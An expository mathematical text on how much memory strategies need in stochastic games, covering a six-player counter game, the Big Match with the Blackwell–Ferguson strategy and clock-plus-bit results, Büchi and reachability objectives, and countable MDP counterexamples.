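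A Nash equilibrium doesn't allow any gain from deviating, however small, so counting errors matter even in rounds that play rarely reaches, such as round 21, which it reaches about once in two million games. Suppose player 0 counts correctly up to round 5 and then keeps c_n at 1/32. From round 5 on, p_n is 1/4 + 1/512, so the A-monitors win with probability slightly more than 1/3 and the B-monitors with probability slightly less than 1/6. In round 6, B₀'s probability of winning is 1/384 below 1/6. Play reaches round 6 with probability 1/64, so the shortfall measured from the start of the game is 1/24,576. B₀ can gain that much by quitting in either round 6 or round 0.

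Even if B₀ waited until round 6, the others would not. When someone is going to quit in round 6, the game is less likely to end in a counter gadget, so the two monitors on duty in round 5 have less than 1/2 to share between them. At least one of them would do better by quitting first. The same reasoning applies to round 4, and so on back to round 0. A mistake that only one play in 64 reaches is therefore enough to break the equilibrium from the start.

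A player might not act on a gain as small as 1/24,576. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) point out in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the published game is a stopping game, and they prove that every equilibrium of a stopping game has an approximate version that eventually becomes memoryless.

Finite memory fails partly because memory updates are deterministic in Ummels and Wojtczak's definition. If player 0 can update memory at random, two memory states are enough. Player 0 starts active and, at the start of each new round, becomes permanently inactive with probability 1/2. On entering the gadget, an active player 0 moves straight to the marked state, and an inactive one keeps tossing the game's coin until the game ends. Player 0 is still active in round n with probability 2^(−n), which is the required value of c_n.

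This works even if the monitors can see the memory state. If player 0 is active, c_n is 1 and the expected value of c_{n+1} is 1/2. If player 0 is inactive, both are 0. In either case, the expected value of c_{n+1} is half of c_n, so the monitors stay indifferent. Randomising only the initial memory state would not work. With deterministic updates, each initial state leads to a sequence of memory states that eventually repeats, so c_n would eventually repeat as well.

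### What the safe exit adds

The argument so far covers equilibria in which player 0 wins with probability 1 once the game has begun. Without player 2, there would also be equilibria in which player 0 wins only some of the time. For example, A₀ is indifferent in round 0 and could quit there half the time, as long as everyone stayed in all later rounds. Player 0 would then win with probability 1/2.

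Player 2 rules out such cases. The safe exit guarantees player 2 a win, so in equilibrium player 2 lets the game begin only if that also leads to a win with probability 1. If player 0 has any chance of winning in equilibrium, player 2 must let the game begin with positive probability. Inside the game, player 2 wins exactly when player 0 does, so player 0 must then win with probability 1. The monitors' conditions and the halving of c_n therefore apply again, and no finite-memory equilibrium with deterministic updates gives player 0 any chance of winning.

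Player 2 therefore takes the exit with probability 1 in every finite-memory equilibrium, and the other five players lose. When player 0 counts, players 0 and 2 win with probability 1, A₀ with probability 1/3, B₀ with 1/6, A₁ with 7/24 and B₁ with 5/24. All players except player 2, who does equally well in both cases, do strictly better in the equilibrium that needs infinite memory.

### Where the need for memory comes from

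The existence theorem for finite turn-based games guarantees that this game has a finite-memory equilibrium, and some of its equilibria need no memory. In one of these, every monitor quits at the first opportunity and player 2 takes the exit. If the game began anyway, the monitors would still be right to quit. An A-monitor who stayed would get nothing, because the B-monitor would quit immediately afterwards. A B-monitor who stayed could win only in the current round's gadget, with probability at most 1/16, compared with 1/6 for quitting. All six players can use positional strategies in this equilibrium, but player 0 loses.

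Any player facing a hostile coalition of all the others needs no memory either. A monitor on duty quits, and player 2 takes the exit. Player 0 cannot guarantee anything, because player 2 may take the exit.

Memory would also be unnecessary if a single planner chose everyone's moves and cared only about each player's overall probability of winning. Ummels and Wojtczak cite a theorem by Etessami and colleagues that memoryless strategies are enough for one decision-maker who wants to reach each of several sets of final states with a probability above that set's threshold. In this game, the planner could let everyone stay and have player 0 move to the marked state with probability 1/4 on each visit in odd rounds and 1/9 in even rounds after round 0. This makes c_n equal to 2/5 in odd rounds and 1/5 in even ones, which are the averages of 2^(−n) over the odd and the even rounds, weighted by the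 probability of reaching each round. All six players then win with the same overall probabilities as when player 0 counts.

But this is not an equilibrium. In round 0, B₀ still wins with probability 1/6 and gains nothing by quitting immediately. If the game reaches round 2, however, the early rounds, in which the correct c_n is largest, are over. A₀ now wins with probability 23/60 and B₀ with only 7/60, so B₀ quits. In an equilibrium, the monitors must have the right probabilities at the start of every round, because they choose again each time. This puts infinitely many conditions on player 0. Each condition ties c_{n+1} to c_n, and this is how the number that player 0 has to remember passes from one round to the next.

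Once play has entered the gadget, every move wins for Player 0, so Player 0 gains nothing by getting c_n right. This is similar to matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Against an opponent who does this, a player loses nothing by choosing differently, but the opponent could exploit any other mixture. Player 0 likewise has to follow a precise rule only because the monitors would react to any other.

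Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, proves that such an equilibrium can be subgame-perfect, so it need not rely on empty threats. But finite memory isn't enough even for an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which player 0 has a chance of winning.

The monitors' only role is to enforce the exact probabilities, and Ummels and Wojtczak show how to replace them with a formal requirement. They give all the choices in their general construction to one player, who must ensure that player 0 wins with probability 1 and that, at the start of every round, each A-monitor on duty has a probability of exactly 1/3 of winning. They write this as a formula in PCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities, together with a condition that rules out randomising over which instruction to simulate next. In the one-counter game, the same calculation as before gives c_{n+1} = c_n/2, so this player still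 has to count the rounds, even though no other player is left who could quit.

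## Why does finite memory fail in the Big Match?

Finite memory fails in the six-player game because a Nash equilibrium allows no error. In the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, finite memory fails even when errors are allowed. The game has two players with opposed interests and only one state in which anyone makes a choice. Its value is 1/2, but without the right kind of memory player 1 cannot guarantee even 1/100.

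### The rules

At every stage the opponent picks 0 or 1, and player 1 simultaneously predicts the choice. A correct prediction earns player 1 one point. The game goes on as long as player 1 predicts 0, but once player 1 predicts 1, the payoff from that stage repeats forever.

| | Opponent picks 0 | Opponent picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 predicts 0 | 1 point, play continues | 0 points, play continues |
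| Player 1 predicts 1 | 0 points at this and every later stage | 1 point at this and every later stage |

Player 1 wants a high long-run average payoff. The opponent can toss a fair coin at every stage, which makes any prediction correct with probability 1/2, so player 1 cannot guarantee an average above 1/2.

If the game lasts a known number of stages, player 1 can guarantee an average of exactly 1/2 per stage by predicting 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain, counting the current one. Suppose this rule earns an average of (k − 1)/2 points in total from the last k − 1 stages. If the opponent picks 1, a prediction of 1 earns k points, and a prediction of 0 earns nothing now and an average of (k − 1)/2 later. If the opponent picks 0, a prediction of 1 earns nothing, and a prediction of 0 earns an average of 1 + (k − 1)/2. Weighted by the probabilities of the two predictions,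 the average total is k/2 whichever number the opponent picks.

To use this rule, player 1 must know the current stage and the length of the game, but doesn't need to remember the opponent's choices. If the game is infinite, or long and of unknown length, player 1 can't count back from the last stage. The rule's probability of predicting 1 tends to 0 as k grows, but a player who never predicts 1 earns nothing against an opponent who always picks 1. The Hide-or-Run game has the same difficulty.

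Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that the value of the infinite game is still 1/2, although player 1 has no optimal strategy. Suppose some strategy guaranteed exactly 1/2. After some history, the strategy must predict 1 with positive probability, or the opponent could hold player 1 to 0 by always picking 1. Take a shortest such history and call the probability p. The opponent can make the choices in that history, then pick 0, then toss a fair coin forever. Player 1 gets 0 forever with probability p and otherwise expects 1/2, so the expected payoff is (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

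### Why a clock alone does not help

A memoryless player 1 predicts 1 with the same probability at every stage. If that probability is 0, the opponent can keep the long-run average payoff at 0 by always picking 1. If it is positive, the opponent can do the same by always picking 0, because player 1 eventually predicts 1 and is wrong.

With a clock, player 1 can choose a different probability p_t for each stage t. The opponent's strategy should depend on whether the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … is infinite or finite.

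If the sum is infinite, player 1 predicts 1 at some stage with probability 1, so the opponent always picks 0. For instance, if p_t = 1/(t + 1), the chance that player 1 has not predicted 1 after 99 stages is 1/100, and it keeps falling towards 0.

If the sum is finite, the probabilities after a late enough stage add up to as little as we like. The opponent picks 0 until that stage and 1 forever after. A prediction of 1 before the switch is wrong, and one after it is correct but very unlikely. If player 1 keeps predicting 0, they earn nothing after the switch. With p_t = 1/(t + 1)², for instance, player 1 predicts 1 at some point with probability 1/2. If the opponent switches after stage 99, the chance that player 1 predicts 1 after the switch is only 1/200. The opponent can make this chance as small as they like by switching later, so every clock-based strategy guarantees exactly 0.

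The future of the game is the same after every history in which player 1 has only predicted 0, and a long-run average doesn't depend on the points earned so far. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (2023), point out that it is wrong to conclude from this that the opponent's past choices don't matter and that no other strategy can do better. They add that the same reasoning would make every strategy worthless.

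### The strategy that keeps a record

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy uses a running record m, the number of times the opponent has picked 0 minus the number of times the opponent has picked 1. Player 1 fixes a whole number M in advance and, at each stage, predicts 1 with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

The record shows how well player 1 is doing. While player 1 predicts 0, every 0 from the opponent earns a point, so a high m means a good average and little reason to risk predicting 1. A low m means the opponent has often picked 1, which keeps player 1's points down but also exposes the opponent to a correct prediction of 1.

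We call r = m + M player 1's reserve. The reserve starts at M, rises by 1 when the opponent picks 0 and falls by 1 when the opponent picks 1. If it reaches 0, player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1. For M = 9, the strategy looks like this.

| Opponent's choices so far | Reserve r | Probability of predicting 1 | Guarantee from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or as many 0s as 1s | 9 | 1/100 | 0.45 |
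| Ten more 0s than 1s | 19 | 1/400 | 0.475 |
| Five more 1s than 0s | 4 | 1/25 | 0.4 |
| Eight more 1s than 0s | 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Nine more 1s than 0s | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula for the last column is r/(2(r + 1)). Renault (2019) proves this guarantee by induction in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. For now, we assign the value 1/2 to any play in which player 1 never predicts 1. Suppose the reserve is r, and the formula is right for reserves r − 1 and r + 1.

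If the opponent picks 1, player 1 either predicts 1 and gets 1 forever, or continues with a reserve of r − 1. On average this is worth

1/(r + 1)² + (1 − 1/(r + 1)²) · (r − 1)/(2r) = r/(2(r + 1)).

If the opponent picks 0, player 1 either gets 0 forever or continues with a reserve of r + 1, which is worth

(1 − 1/(r + 1)²) · (r + 1)/(2(r + 2)) = r/(2(r + 1)).

The two results are equal, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one number over the other. If the opponent picks 1, player 1's prospects get worse, but the chance of having just won makes up for it. If the opponent picks 0, player 1 has risked a wrong prediction, but the better prospects after surviving that risk make up for it. Player 1 needs the record to work out how much risk the earlier stages have already offset, even though the record can't be used to predict the opponent's next choice.

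We can count an endless play as 1/2 because the reserve never falls below 0. With M = 9, the opponent's 1s never outnumber the 0s by more than nine while the game continues, so after t stages player 1 has at least (t − 9)/2 points. The average is therefore at least 1/2 − 9/(2t), which tends to 1/2 as t grows.

With M = 9, the strategy guarantees a long-run average of 0.45. Renault's bound for the first T stages is M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T), or 0.445 for T = 900. The same strategy works for every large T, so player 1 doesn't need to know T. With M = 99, the long-run guarantee rises to 0.495, and player 1 starts by predicting 1 with probability 1/10,000.

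An opponent who alternates between 0 and 1 holds player 1 to exactly 0.45. The reserve then alternates between 9 and 10. In each round of two stages, player 1 predicts 1 wrongly with probability 1/100 and correctly with probability 99/100 · 1/121 = 9/1,100. Player 1's first prediction of 1 is therefore correct with probability 9/20, or 0.45.

The sunk-cost argument is correct for a single restart. At any one stage, player 1 could discard the record and start again with a reserve of 9, which would again guarantee 0.45 from that stage on. But a player who restarts at every stage predicts 1 with probability 1/100 forever, a memoryless strategy that guarantees nothing.

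Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman cite a theorem by Levy that near-optimal strategies still exist if player 1's record of the opponent's choices lags behind play, with a delay at stage n of order n/(log n)^β for any β above 1. If the delay grows faster than n/log log n, every strategy in the Big Match is worthless.

### Why the record cannot have an upper limit

The simplest way to make Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy finite is to stop counting when the reserve reaches some maximum, say 1,000. An opponent who always picks 0 will raise the reserve to that maximum. If player 1 then has a 1/1,001² chance of predicting 1 at every stage, they will eventually do so and be wrong.

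Player 1 could instead stop predicting 1 while the reserve is at its maximum of 1,000. The opponent then picks 1 whenever the reserve is at that maximum and 0 whenever it is lower. Player 1 therefore predicts 1 only when the opponent picks 0, and eventually does so, which makes the payoff 0 again.

Every finite machine without a clock fails for a similar reason, even if it updates its memory at random and keeps it private. The argument is the same as for Simplified Bad Match, except that the opponent needs a biased coin. The opponent picks 1 with probability 1% at each stage until, with probability at least 99%, player 1 has either predicted 1 or will never do so. The opponent then switches to always picking 1. If player 1 predicted 1 before the switch, the prediction was correct with probability 1%. If player 1 never predicts 1, they earn nothing after the switch. Player 1's payoff is therefore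 at most 2%, and the opponent can make it as small as they like by changing the two percentages.

### Why a clock and public memory still fail

A clock lets player 1 lower the probability of predicting 1 over time without counting anything in memory, so the argument above does not apply. *The Big Match in Small Space* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký, 2016) proves that a clock and finite memory still guarantee nothing if player 1 updates the memory deterministically.

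Because the updates are deterministic, the opponent always knows the current memory state. The opponent's plan can therefore be a table with a row for each memory state, a column for each stage, and the number to pick in each cell. Suppose player 1 has ten memory states and the opponent wants to hold the payoff below 2%. The opponent starts with 0 in every cell and revises the plan as follows.

1. As long as player 1 predicts 0, play follows a single path through the table. If player 1's payoff against the current plan is below 2%, the opponent stops revising.
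2. Otherwise, the opponent uses the fact that correct predictions of 1 contribute less than 1%, which step 3 ensures. At least 1% must come from plays in which player 1 never predicts 1. Such plays must have positive probability, and the path must run through 0s in at least 1% of all stages in the long run.
3. If player 1 may never predict 1, the probabilities of doing so along the path have a finite sum. The opponent picks a stage after which they add up to almost nothing, and changes every later cell on the path to 1. By choosing later and later stages for successive revisions, the opponent keeps the total chance of a correct prediction of 1 below 1%.

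Each revision changes 0s to 1s in at least 1% of the stages on one path. The table has ten rows, so that is at least one in 1,000 of its cells. After 1,000 revisions no 0s would be left, so the process must stop, and it can only stop with a plan that holds player 1 below 2%.

Hansen and colleagues extend this in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* to finite memory that player 1 updates at random but the opponent can see. Play no longer follows a single path, so one revised plan may not be enough. The opponent prepares a long sequence of plans, each with at least as many 1s as the one before, and secretly draws one at random. If player 1 has ten memory states, at most eleven of the plans give player 1 an expected payoff of 1% or more at any late enough stage. If the opponent draws from over 1,100 plans, player 1's expected payoff at that stage is therefore below 2%.

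### How one hidden bit is enough

For a long time nobody knew whether a clock and finite private memory could do better. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman proved that they can. For any ε > 0, a clock and two memory states are enough for an ε-optimal strategy.

Player 1 divides the game into epochs, and an epoch's length eventually grows like the logarithm of its number. Player 1 starts each long epoch in an "alert" memory state. While alert, player 1 predicts 1 with a probability that depends on the clock. Whenever the opponent picks 0, an alert player 1 stays alert with probability (1 − ε)² and otherwise relaxes and predicts 0 for the rest of the epoch. When the opponent picks 1, player 1 doesn't change state.

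This reproduces a running record without storing one. Let s be the length of the epoch, and let m be the number of 0s minus the number of 1s that the opponent has picked so far in it. The probability, as calculated at the start of the epoch, that player 1 will first predict 1 at a given stage is

ε(1 − ε)^(s − 1 + m).

The clock alone would multiply the probability of predicting 1 by 1/(1 − ε) from each stage to the next. If the opponent picks 1, nothing else changes, so the probability rises by that factor. If the opponent picks 0, the probability is also multiplied by (1 − ε)², the chance of staying alert, so overall it is multiplied by 1 − ε and falls. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy likewise raises this probability after every 1 and lowers it after every 0.

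The memory has to be private. An opponent who could see the bit would pick 0 while player 1 was alert and 1 once player 1 had relaxed, and player 1 would win almost nothing.

The epochs must be long enough to limit player 1's losses but short enough that player 1 reacts strongly enough to an opponent who mostly picks 1. Player 1 can wrongly predict 1 in any epoch, but the expected loss in epoch i is at most of order 1/i^(1 + ε). These losses have a finite sum, and player 1 can make it small by taking no risks in the early epochs, which last only one stage each. With the chosen lengths, the expected gain from an epoch with clearly too many 1s is at least of order 1/i^(1 − ε²). If such epochs made up a fixed share of the game, these gains would have an infinite sum. Player 1's total gain is bounded, so the share of such epochs must shrink to 0 as long as player 1 has not predicted 1.

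The same three mathematicians later proved that a clock and finite private memory are enough for ε-optimal play in every absorbing game, which is a game where play can leave only one of the states. It is still an open question whether this is true of every finite stochastic game.

### How much memory player 1 needs

The table lists the results so far for the Big Match and two that follow. An entry of 1/2 means that player 1 can guarantee any payoff below 1/2.

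| Player 1's memory | Without a clock | With a clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Finite and public | 0 | 0 |
| Finite and private | 0 | 1/2 |
| Public, about log n memory states by stage n | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Public with deterministic updates, about n memory states by stage n | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy belongs in the last row, since the reserve can take about n different values in the first n stages. Without a clock, a strategy with deterministic updates needs at least that many memory states. If a stage adds no new state to those player 1 could already have reached, then no later stage does either, because the updates from those states lead only to each other. Player 1 would then have a finite memory, which guarantees nothing. So every stage must make at least one new memory state reachable.

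Random updates bring the number down from order n to order log n. Hansen and colleagues prove this for every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game, starting from a general strategy that Mertens and Neyman published in 1981. That strategy also keeps a running score of player 1's results, and player 1 plays more patiently when the score is high. In the new version the score can take only the values

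M, γM, γ²M, γ³M, …,

where γ is slightly larger than 1, so player 1 only has to remember the exponent. Suppose γ is 1.01, the score stands at 1,000,000, and the original strategy would now add 1. The nearest higher value is 1,010,000. Player 1 moves up to it with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise leaves the score alone, so the expected increase is still 1. Computer scientists use the same trick, called approximate counting, to count large numbers of events in very little storage.

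With γ = 1.01, about 1,400 memory states cover all scores from M to a million times M, and twice as many are enough for a trillion times M. The number of memory bits grows only like log log n. The strategy works even if the opponent sees the current memory state, because the proof bounds player 1's expected results given that state.

A long, unlikely run of random updates could still take player 1 through as many memory states as a deterministic strategy needs. But the probability that player 1 uses more than a certain multiple of log n states within n stages is at most 1/n². If the updates may also depend on the clock, player 1 can always keep the number of states within a limit of order log n.

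Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký had earlier reduced the number of memory states to a power of log n, but only for absorbing games and with private memory. Their player 1 samples the opponent's choices at random stages, applies a version of Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy to the sample, and predicts 0 at all other stages. If the payoff is the limit superior of the averages, player 1 only needs a good average infinitely often, and the memory can grow as slowly as we like. The limit inferior is harder because a small sample may miss long bad stretches, which count against player 1 even if good ones follow. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký also prove that a player with very few memory states needs to randomise with very small probabilities.

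Hansen and colleagues extend the bounds to games with several players by treating one player as player 1 and all the others as a single opponent. Order log n public memory states are then enough for player 1 to come within any fixed error of what they can guarantee against a hostile coalition. The impossibility results also hold in these games, because the coalition can let one member choose between 0 and 1.

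### Against an opponent without memory

In these arguments, the opponent's best replies all depend on changing behaviour at the right moment, for instance by picking 0 for a long time and then switching to 1. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, asked what happens if the opponent must use a memoryless strategy that is unknown to player 1. Their question comes from robust Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker is unsure of the transition probabilities and prepares for the worst ones. An imagined adversary chooses the probabilities once and cannot change them later.

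If the opponent in the Big Match picks 1 with the same probability y at every stage, player 1 can guarantee exactly 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to make the first prediction and predicting 0 forever after. If the coin makes player 1 predict 1, the expected payoff is y at every stage. Otherwise, it is 1 − y at every stage. The average is 1/2, whatever y is. A machine with two memory states can play this strategy, and so can a player with only a clock.

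A small change to the game separates these two kinds of player. Grand-Clément and Vieille give the opponent a third option, which we call a pass. When the opponent passes, player 1 earns half a point whatever the prediction, and a prediction of 1 does not freeze the payoff. The opponent might now pass at the first stage and waste player 1's only prediction of 1. Player 1 can avoid this by tossing a fair coin before every stage, predicting 1 after heads and switching permanently to 0 after the first tails. Two memory states are enough for this strategy, which again guarantees exactly 1/2 in the long run.

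A clock alone is not enough in this version. If play never stops, the coin tosses produce k predictions of 1 with probability 1/2^(k + 1), and every near-optimal strategy that ignores the opponent's choices must come close to this distribution, which has mean 1 and variance 2. A player with only a clock decides independently at each stage whether to predict 1, so the number of such predictions has a variance no larger than its mean.

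Grand-Clément and Vieille prove that two memory states are enough against a memoryless opponent in a class of absorbing games that includes the Big Match. They also construct an absorbing game outside this class where player 1 must react to such an opponent's choices to play near-optimally.

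## Can a clock replace memory of past play?

In the Big Match, a clock doesn't help player 1 unless she also has private memory or a memory that keeps growing. A clock is more useful with a Büchi objective, which only requires the player to reach certain states infinitely often. A clock alone still isn't enough for ε-optimal play in every finite concurrent Büchi game, but a clock and one bit of memory that the opponent can see are.

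### Risks that add up

In Simplified Bad Match, the repeated Hide-or-Run game, the player must get home infinitely often, and the opponent has one snowball per trip. A throw hits a running player, who then loses for good, but lets a hiding player get home.

The risk on a trip is the probability with which the player runs in each round of that trip. A player who never runs may never get home, and one who takes the same positive risk on every trip is certain to lose eventually. But if the risks on successive trips are ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, they add up to only ε.

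It isn't enough for the risks to shrink to 0. If the risk on trip n is 1% divided by n, the sum grows without limit, and an opponent who always throws eventually hits with probability 1. (This takes a while. The player's chance of survival only falls to one half after about 10^30 trips.)

### Why a clock alone fails

These risks depend on the number of trips, but a clock counts rounds, assuming every round takes equally long. A trip can last one round or a million, depending largely on the opponent. A player who starts with a 0.5% risk and halves it after every round has less than a 1% chance of ever running, so an opponent who waits will probably keep them behind the bush forever.

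Other schedules fail too, for much the same reason as in the Big Match. If the probabilities of running in successive rounds have an infinite sum, the opponent can throw in every round, and with probability 1 the player is eventually hit by a snowball while running. If the sum is finite, the opponent can wait in every round, and with probability 1 the player gets home only finitely many times. Every strategy that uses only a clock therefore guarantees exactly 0.

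*Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kiefer, Shirmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding proof for the Bad Match, where running while the opponent waits wins for good. An opponent who always waits might lose that game, so when the sum is finite, the opponent throws at first and switches to waiting at a late stage, as in the Big Match.

### What the extra bit records

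With one extra bit, the player can divide the game into phases of fixed lengths. They use the clock to tell which phase it is and the bit to record whether they have been home in that phase. Say phase i lasts 100 · 2^i rounds. Until the player has been home in phase i, they run with probability 1/(100 · 2^i) in each round. After that they hide until the phase ends.

Phase 1 lasts 200 rounds, and the player at first runs with probability 1/200 in each. If the opponent throws during this time, the snowball hits with probability 1/200. Otherwise the player gets home and takes no more risks until phase 2. The risks from all phases add up to at most

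1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + … = 1/100.

If the opponent waits throughout a phase, the player gets home with probability about 63%. More generally, every phase has at least a 63% chance of ending the player's exposure, by a hit or a return home. There are infinitely many phases, so the player gets home infinitely often with probability at least 99%.

Without the bit, the player would keep taking risks after getting home. An opponent who threw in all 200 rounds of phase 1 would then hit with probability 63% instead of 0.5%, and the same would happen in every later phase.

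The bit can be public, because an opponent who knows that the player is taking risks still has only one throw before the player either loses or gets home. A clock and a public bit are worthless in the Big Match, where the player needs good results in a fixed share of all stages. In this game, one visit home per phase is enough, however long the phases become.

Kiefer and colleagues prove that a clock and one public bit are enough for ε-optimal play in every Büchi game with finitely or countably many states, if the opponent has finitely many actions at each state. A single such strategy works from every starting state, and in turn-based games it doesn't need to randomise. The result was new even for finite concurrent games.

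Phases of fixed length don't work in general, because the opponent may be able to influence how long the player takes to reach the next target. The proof instead fixes the player's choices state by state. It first makes the clock part of each state, so that no state can occur twice in a play. It then takes a finite set of states and finds choices that, with high probability, lead from there to a target without leaving some larger finite set. It fixes these choices throughout the original set. In the rest of the larger set, it fixes them only for a player whose bit is 1, which means the player is on the way to a target. The choices for a player whose bit is 0 stay open until the proof repeats the procedure with a bigger finite set.

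Every step may lower the value slightly, so the losses must have a finite sum, like the risks of running. For example, 99% of the value remains overall if the first step keeps a fraction 0.99^(1/2), the second 0.99^(1/4), the third 0.99^(1/8) and so on, because the exponents add up to 1.

In a game with infinitely many states, a player may also want to visit no state infinitely often. Memoryless strategies are enough for this objective, called transience. In their proof, Kiefer and colleagues give every action a positive probability, chosen by the player, of moving to a losing state. A player with memory can choose probabilities that add up to at most ε, so the value of the game doesn't change. A memoryless player has the same probability at every visit to a state, so returning to that state infinitely often would lead to the losing state with probability 1. For memoryless strategies, transience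 is therefore the same as never reaching the losing state, apart from events of probability 0, and the proof only needs to find a strategy that avoids the losing state.

### One player and infinitely many states

In finite turn-based games, a player with a Büchi objective needs no memory. In the repeated Hide-or-Run game, a player needs memory because the players move simultaneously. With infinitely many states, a player can need memory even without an opponent.

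Suppose a player repeatedly chooses a whole number i, loses for good with probability 2^(−i), and otherwise returns to choose again. The goal is to return infinitely often. Under any finite-memory strategy, the average risk per choice never falls below some fixed positive number, so the player eventually loses with probability 1. A player with a clock can choose k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and so on, and loses with total probability at most 2^(−k).

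Theodore Hill gave an example in which the player also has to avoid being too careful. Choosing i now reaches a target with probability 2^(−i) and loses for good with probability 3^(−i). A player who chooses each number once expects to reach only one target, and so reaches only finitely many with probability 1. The player can instead choose each number i for a block of 2^i turns. Each block then brings one target on average, while the expected number of losses in block i is at most (2/3)^i, which has a finite sum. Starting with a late enough block makes that sum as small as we like.

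In 1979, Hill proved that a clock is always enough if the player has a choice at only finitely many states, and asked whether a clock is enough in general. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game where a clock is not enough.

In this game the player moves along an infinite row of trees. At tree n, the player enters with probability 1/n and otherwise moves on to the next tree. A tree of height n contains two subtrees of height n − 1, one after the other, and a tree of height 0 is a single target state. Each subtree is open with probability 0.7, and the player can then enter it or pass it by. Each time the player enters a subtree of tree n, they lose for good with probability 1/(n² + 1).

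A player with one bit can enter every subtree on offer until they reach a target, and then pass by everything else in that tree. Leaving aside the risk of losing, this reaches a target in any tree with probability at least 40/49, or about 82%. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so a player who never loses reaches infinitely many targets with probability 1. In tree n the player enters at most n subtrees on average. Counting the 1/n chance of being in the tree at all, the risk from tree n is at most

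1/n · n · 1/(n² + 1) = 1/(n² + 1).

These risks have a finite sum, which the player can make as small as they like by passing by everything in the early trees.

Without the bit, the player can't stop after the first success. In tree 20, a player who entered every subtree they reached would enter about 2,900 on average if no accident occurred, compared with at most 20 for the player with the bit. A player who followed only one path through the tree would take few risks but reach a target with probability 0.7^20, less than 0.1%.

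Kiefer and colleagues prove that, for every memoryless strategy, the probability of losing in a tree is at least 0.008 times the probability of reaching a target there safely. Any memoryless strategy with any chance of surviving forever therefore reaches only finitely many targets. To make the clock useless as well, they lengthen some of the paths so that every route to a given state takes the same number of steps. The state then determines the time, so every strategy that uses only a clock wins with probability 0, although the value is 1 and the player never has more than two moves.

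### Reaching a target once

Reachability needs less memory, at least when both players have finitely many actions at each state. Secchi proved in 1997 that each starting state then has ε-optimal memoryless strategies. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) outline the reason in *Stochastic Reachability Games on Countably Infinite Graphs*. The player can guarantee reaching the target within a time limit with a probability that approaches the value as the limit grows, so a near-optimal player can ignore what happens after a long enough limit. Until then, the play very probably stays within a finite set of states, and memoryless strategies are enough in finite reachability games.

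The strategy may depend on the starting state because this finite set does. In a version of the Big Match played on positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, player 1 wins by reaching position 0 or by correctly predicting 1, and loses by wrongly predicting 1. If player 1 predicts 0, play moves one position down when the opponent picks 0 and one position up when the opponent picks 1. The value from position x is (x + 2)/(2x + 2), always above 1/2. A player who knows the starting position can work out their reserve from the current position, so they can use Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy without remembering anything.

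But no single memoryless strategy works well from every starting position. If its probabilities of predicting 1 sum to infinity over all positions, an opponent can start far out and always pick 0. The player then passes every position on the way down and will probably predict 1 before reaching 0. If the sum is finite, the opponent can start far out and always pick 1, so that play keeps moving outward, where the player hardly ever predicts 1. Kiefer and colleagues prove that one public bit solves this problem in every reachability game where both players have finitely many actions at each state.

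Exactly optimal play can take much more memory. In another of their examples, chance draws a number i with probability 2^(−i). The opponent can accept lottery i, which the player wins with probability 1 − 2^(−i), or hand the decision to the player. The player then goes through lotteries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can stop at any of them. To be optimal, the player must do at least as well as lottery i, and so has to remember i. If a player with finite memory wins with probability 0.999 from their best memory state, the opponent gains by handing over the decision whenever i is at least 10. A clock doesn't help, because the handover happens at the same time for every i.

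### An opponent with infinitely many actions

If the opponent has infinitely many actions, even ε-optimal play can require more than a clock and finite private memory. Kiefer and colleagues build a game that shows this from a turn-based version of the Big Match on positions. At each position, the player announces a probability of predicting 1, the opponent picks 0 or 1, and a random draw with that probability then determines the prediction.

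Suppose the opponent chooses the starting position, and a wrong prediction of 1 sends play back to that choice instead of ending the game. The player can then win with probability 1. After the opponent chooses a position, the player uses a strategy suited to it for long enough to win with probability at least 1/4. If that fails, the player predicts 1 with certainty, which either wins or starts a new attempt. After 20 attempts, the probability of not having won is at most about 0.3%.

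A player without memory can't adapt to the starting position, so on attempt i the opponent can start far enough out that the player succeeds with probability at most ε/2^i. These bounds sum to ε, so the player's total chance of winning is at most ε.

Kiefer and colleagues make a clock useless by letting the opponent wait any finite number of stages before play reaches a position. A player with a clock can vary the probability of predicting 1 at that position according to the arrival time. But these probabilities come arbitrarily close to some fixed number infinitely often. The opponent can always wait until the current probability is close to that number, so the player's strategy works almost like a memoryless one.

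Finite memory still helps in this game, so the construction nests copies of it. The game with delays is G_1. In G_2, the player has to win a copy of G_1 before every prediction, and the opponent chooses where in that copy play begins. G_(k+1) is built from G_k in the same way. Kiefer and colleagues prove by induction that a player with a clock and k private memory states can guarantee nothing in G_k.

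Suppose this is true of G_k, and a player has k + 1 memory states in G_(k+1). For each position, we consider the highest probability with which the opponent can make the player either lose the inner game or predict 1 immediately after winning it. This probability depends on the player's memory state, and we take the lowest of the k + 1 values that the opponent can still force at arbitrarily late times.

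If these probabilities sum to infinity over all positions, the opponent guesses the player's memory state at random each time, with a 1/(k + 1) chance of being right, and acts on the guess. The sum is still infinite after dividing by k + 1. So if play starts far enough out and the opponent always picks 0, the player almost certainly loses an inner game or wrongly predicts 1 before reaching position 0.

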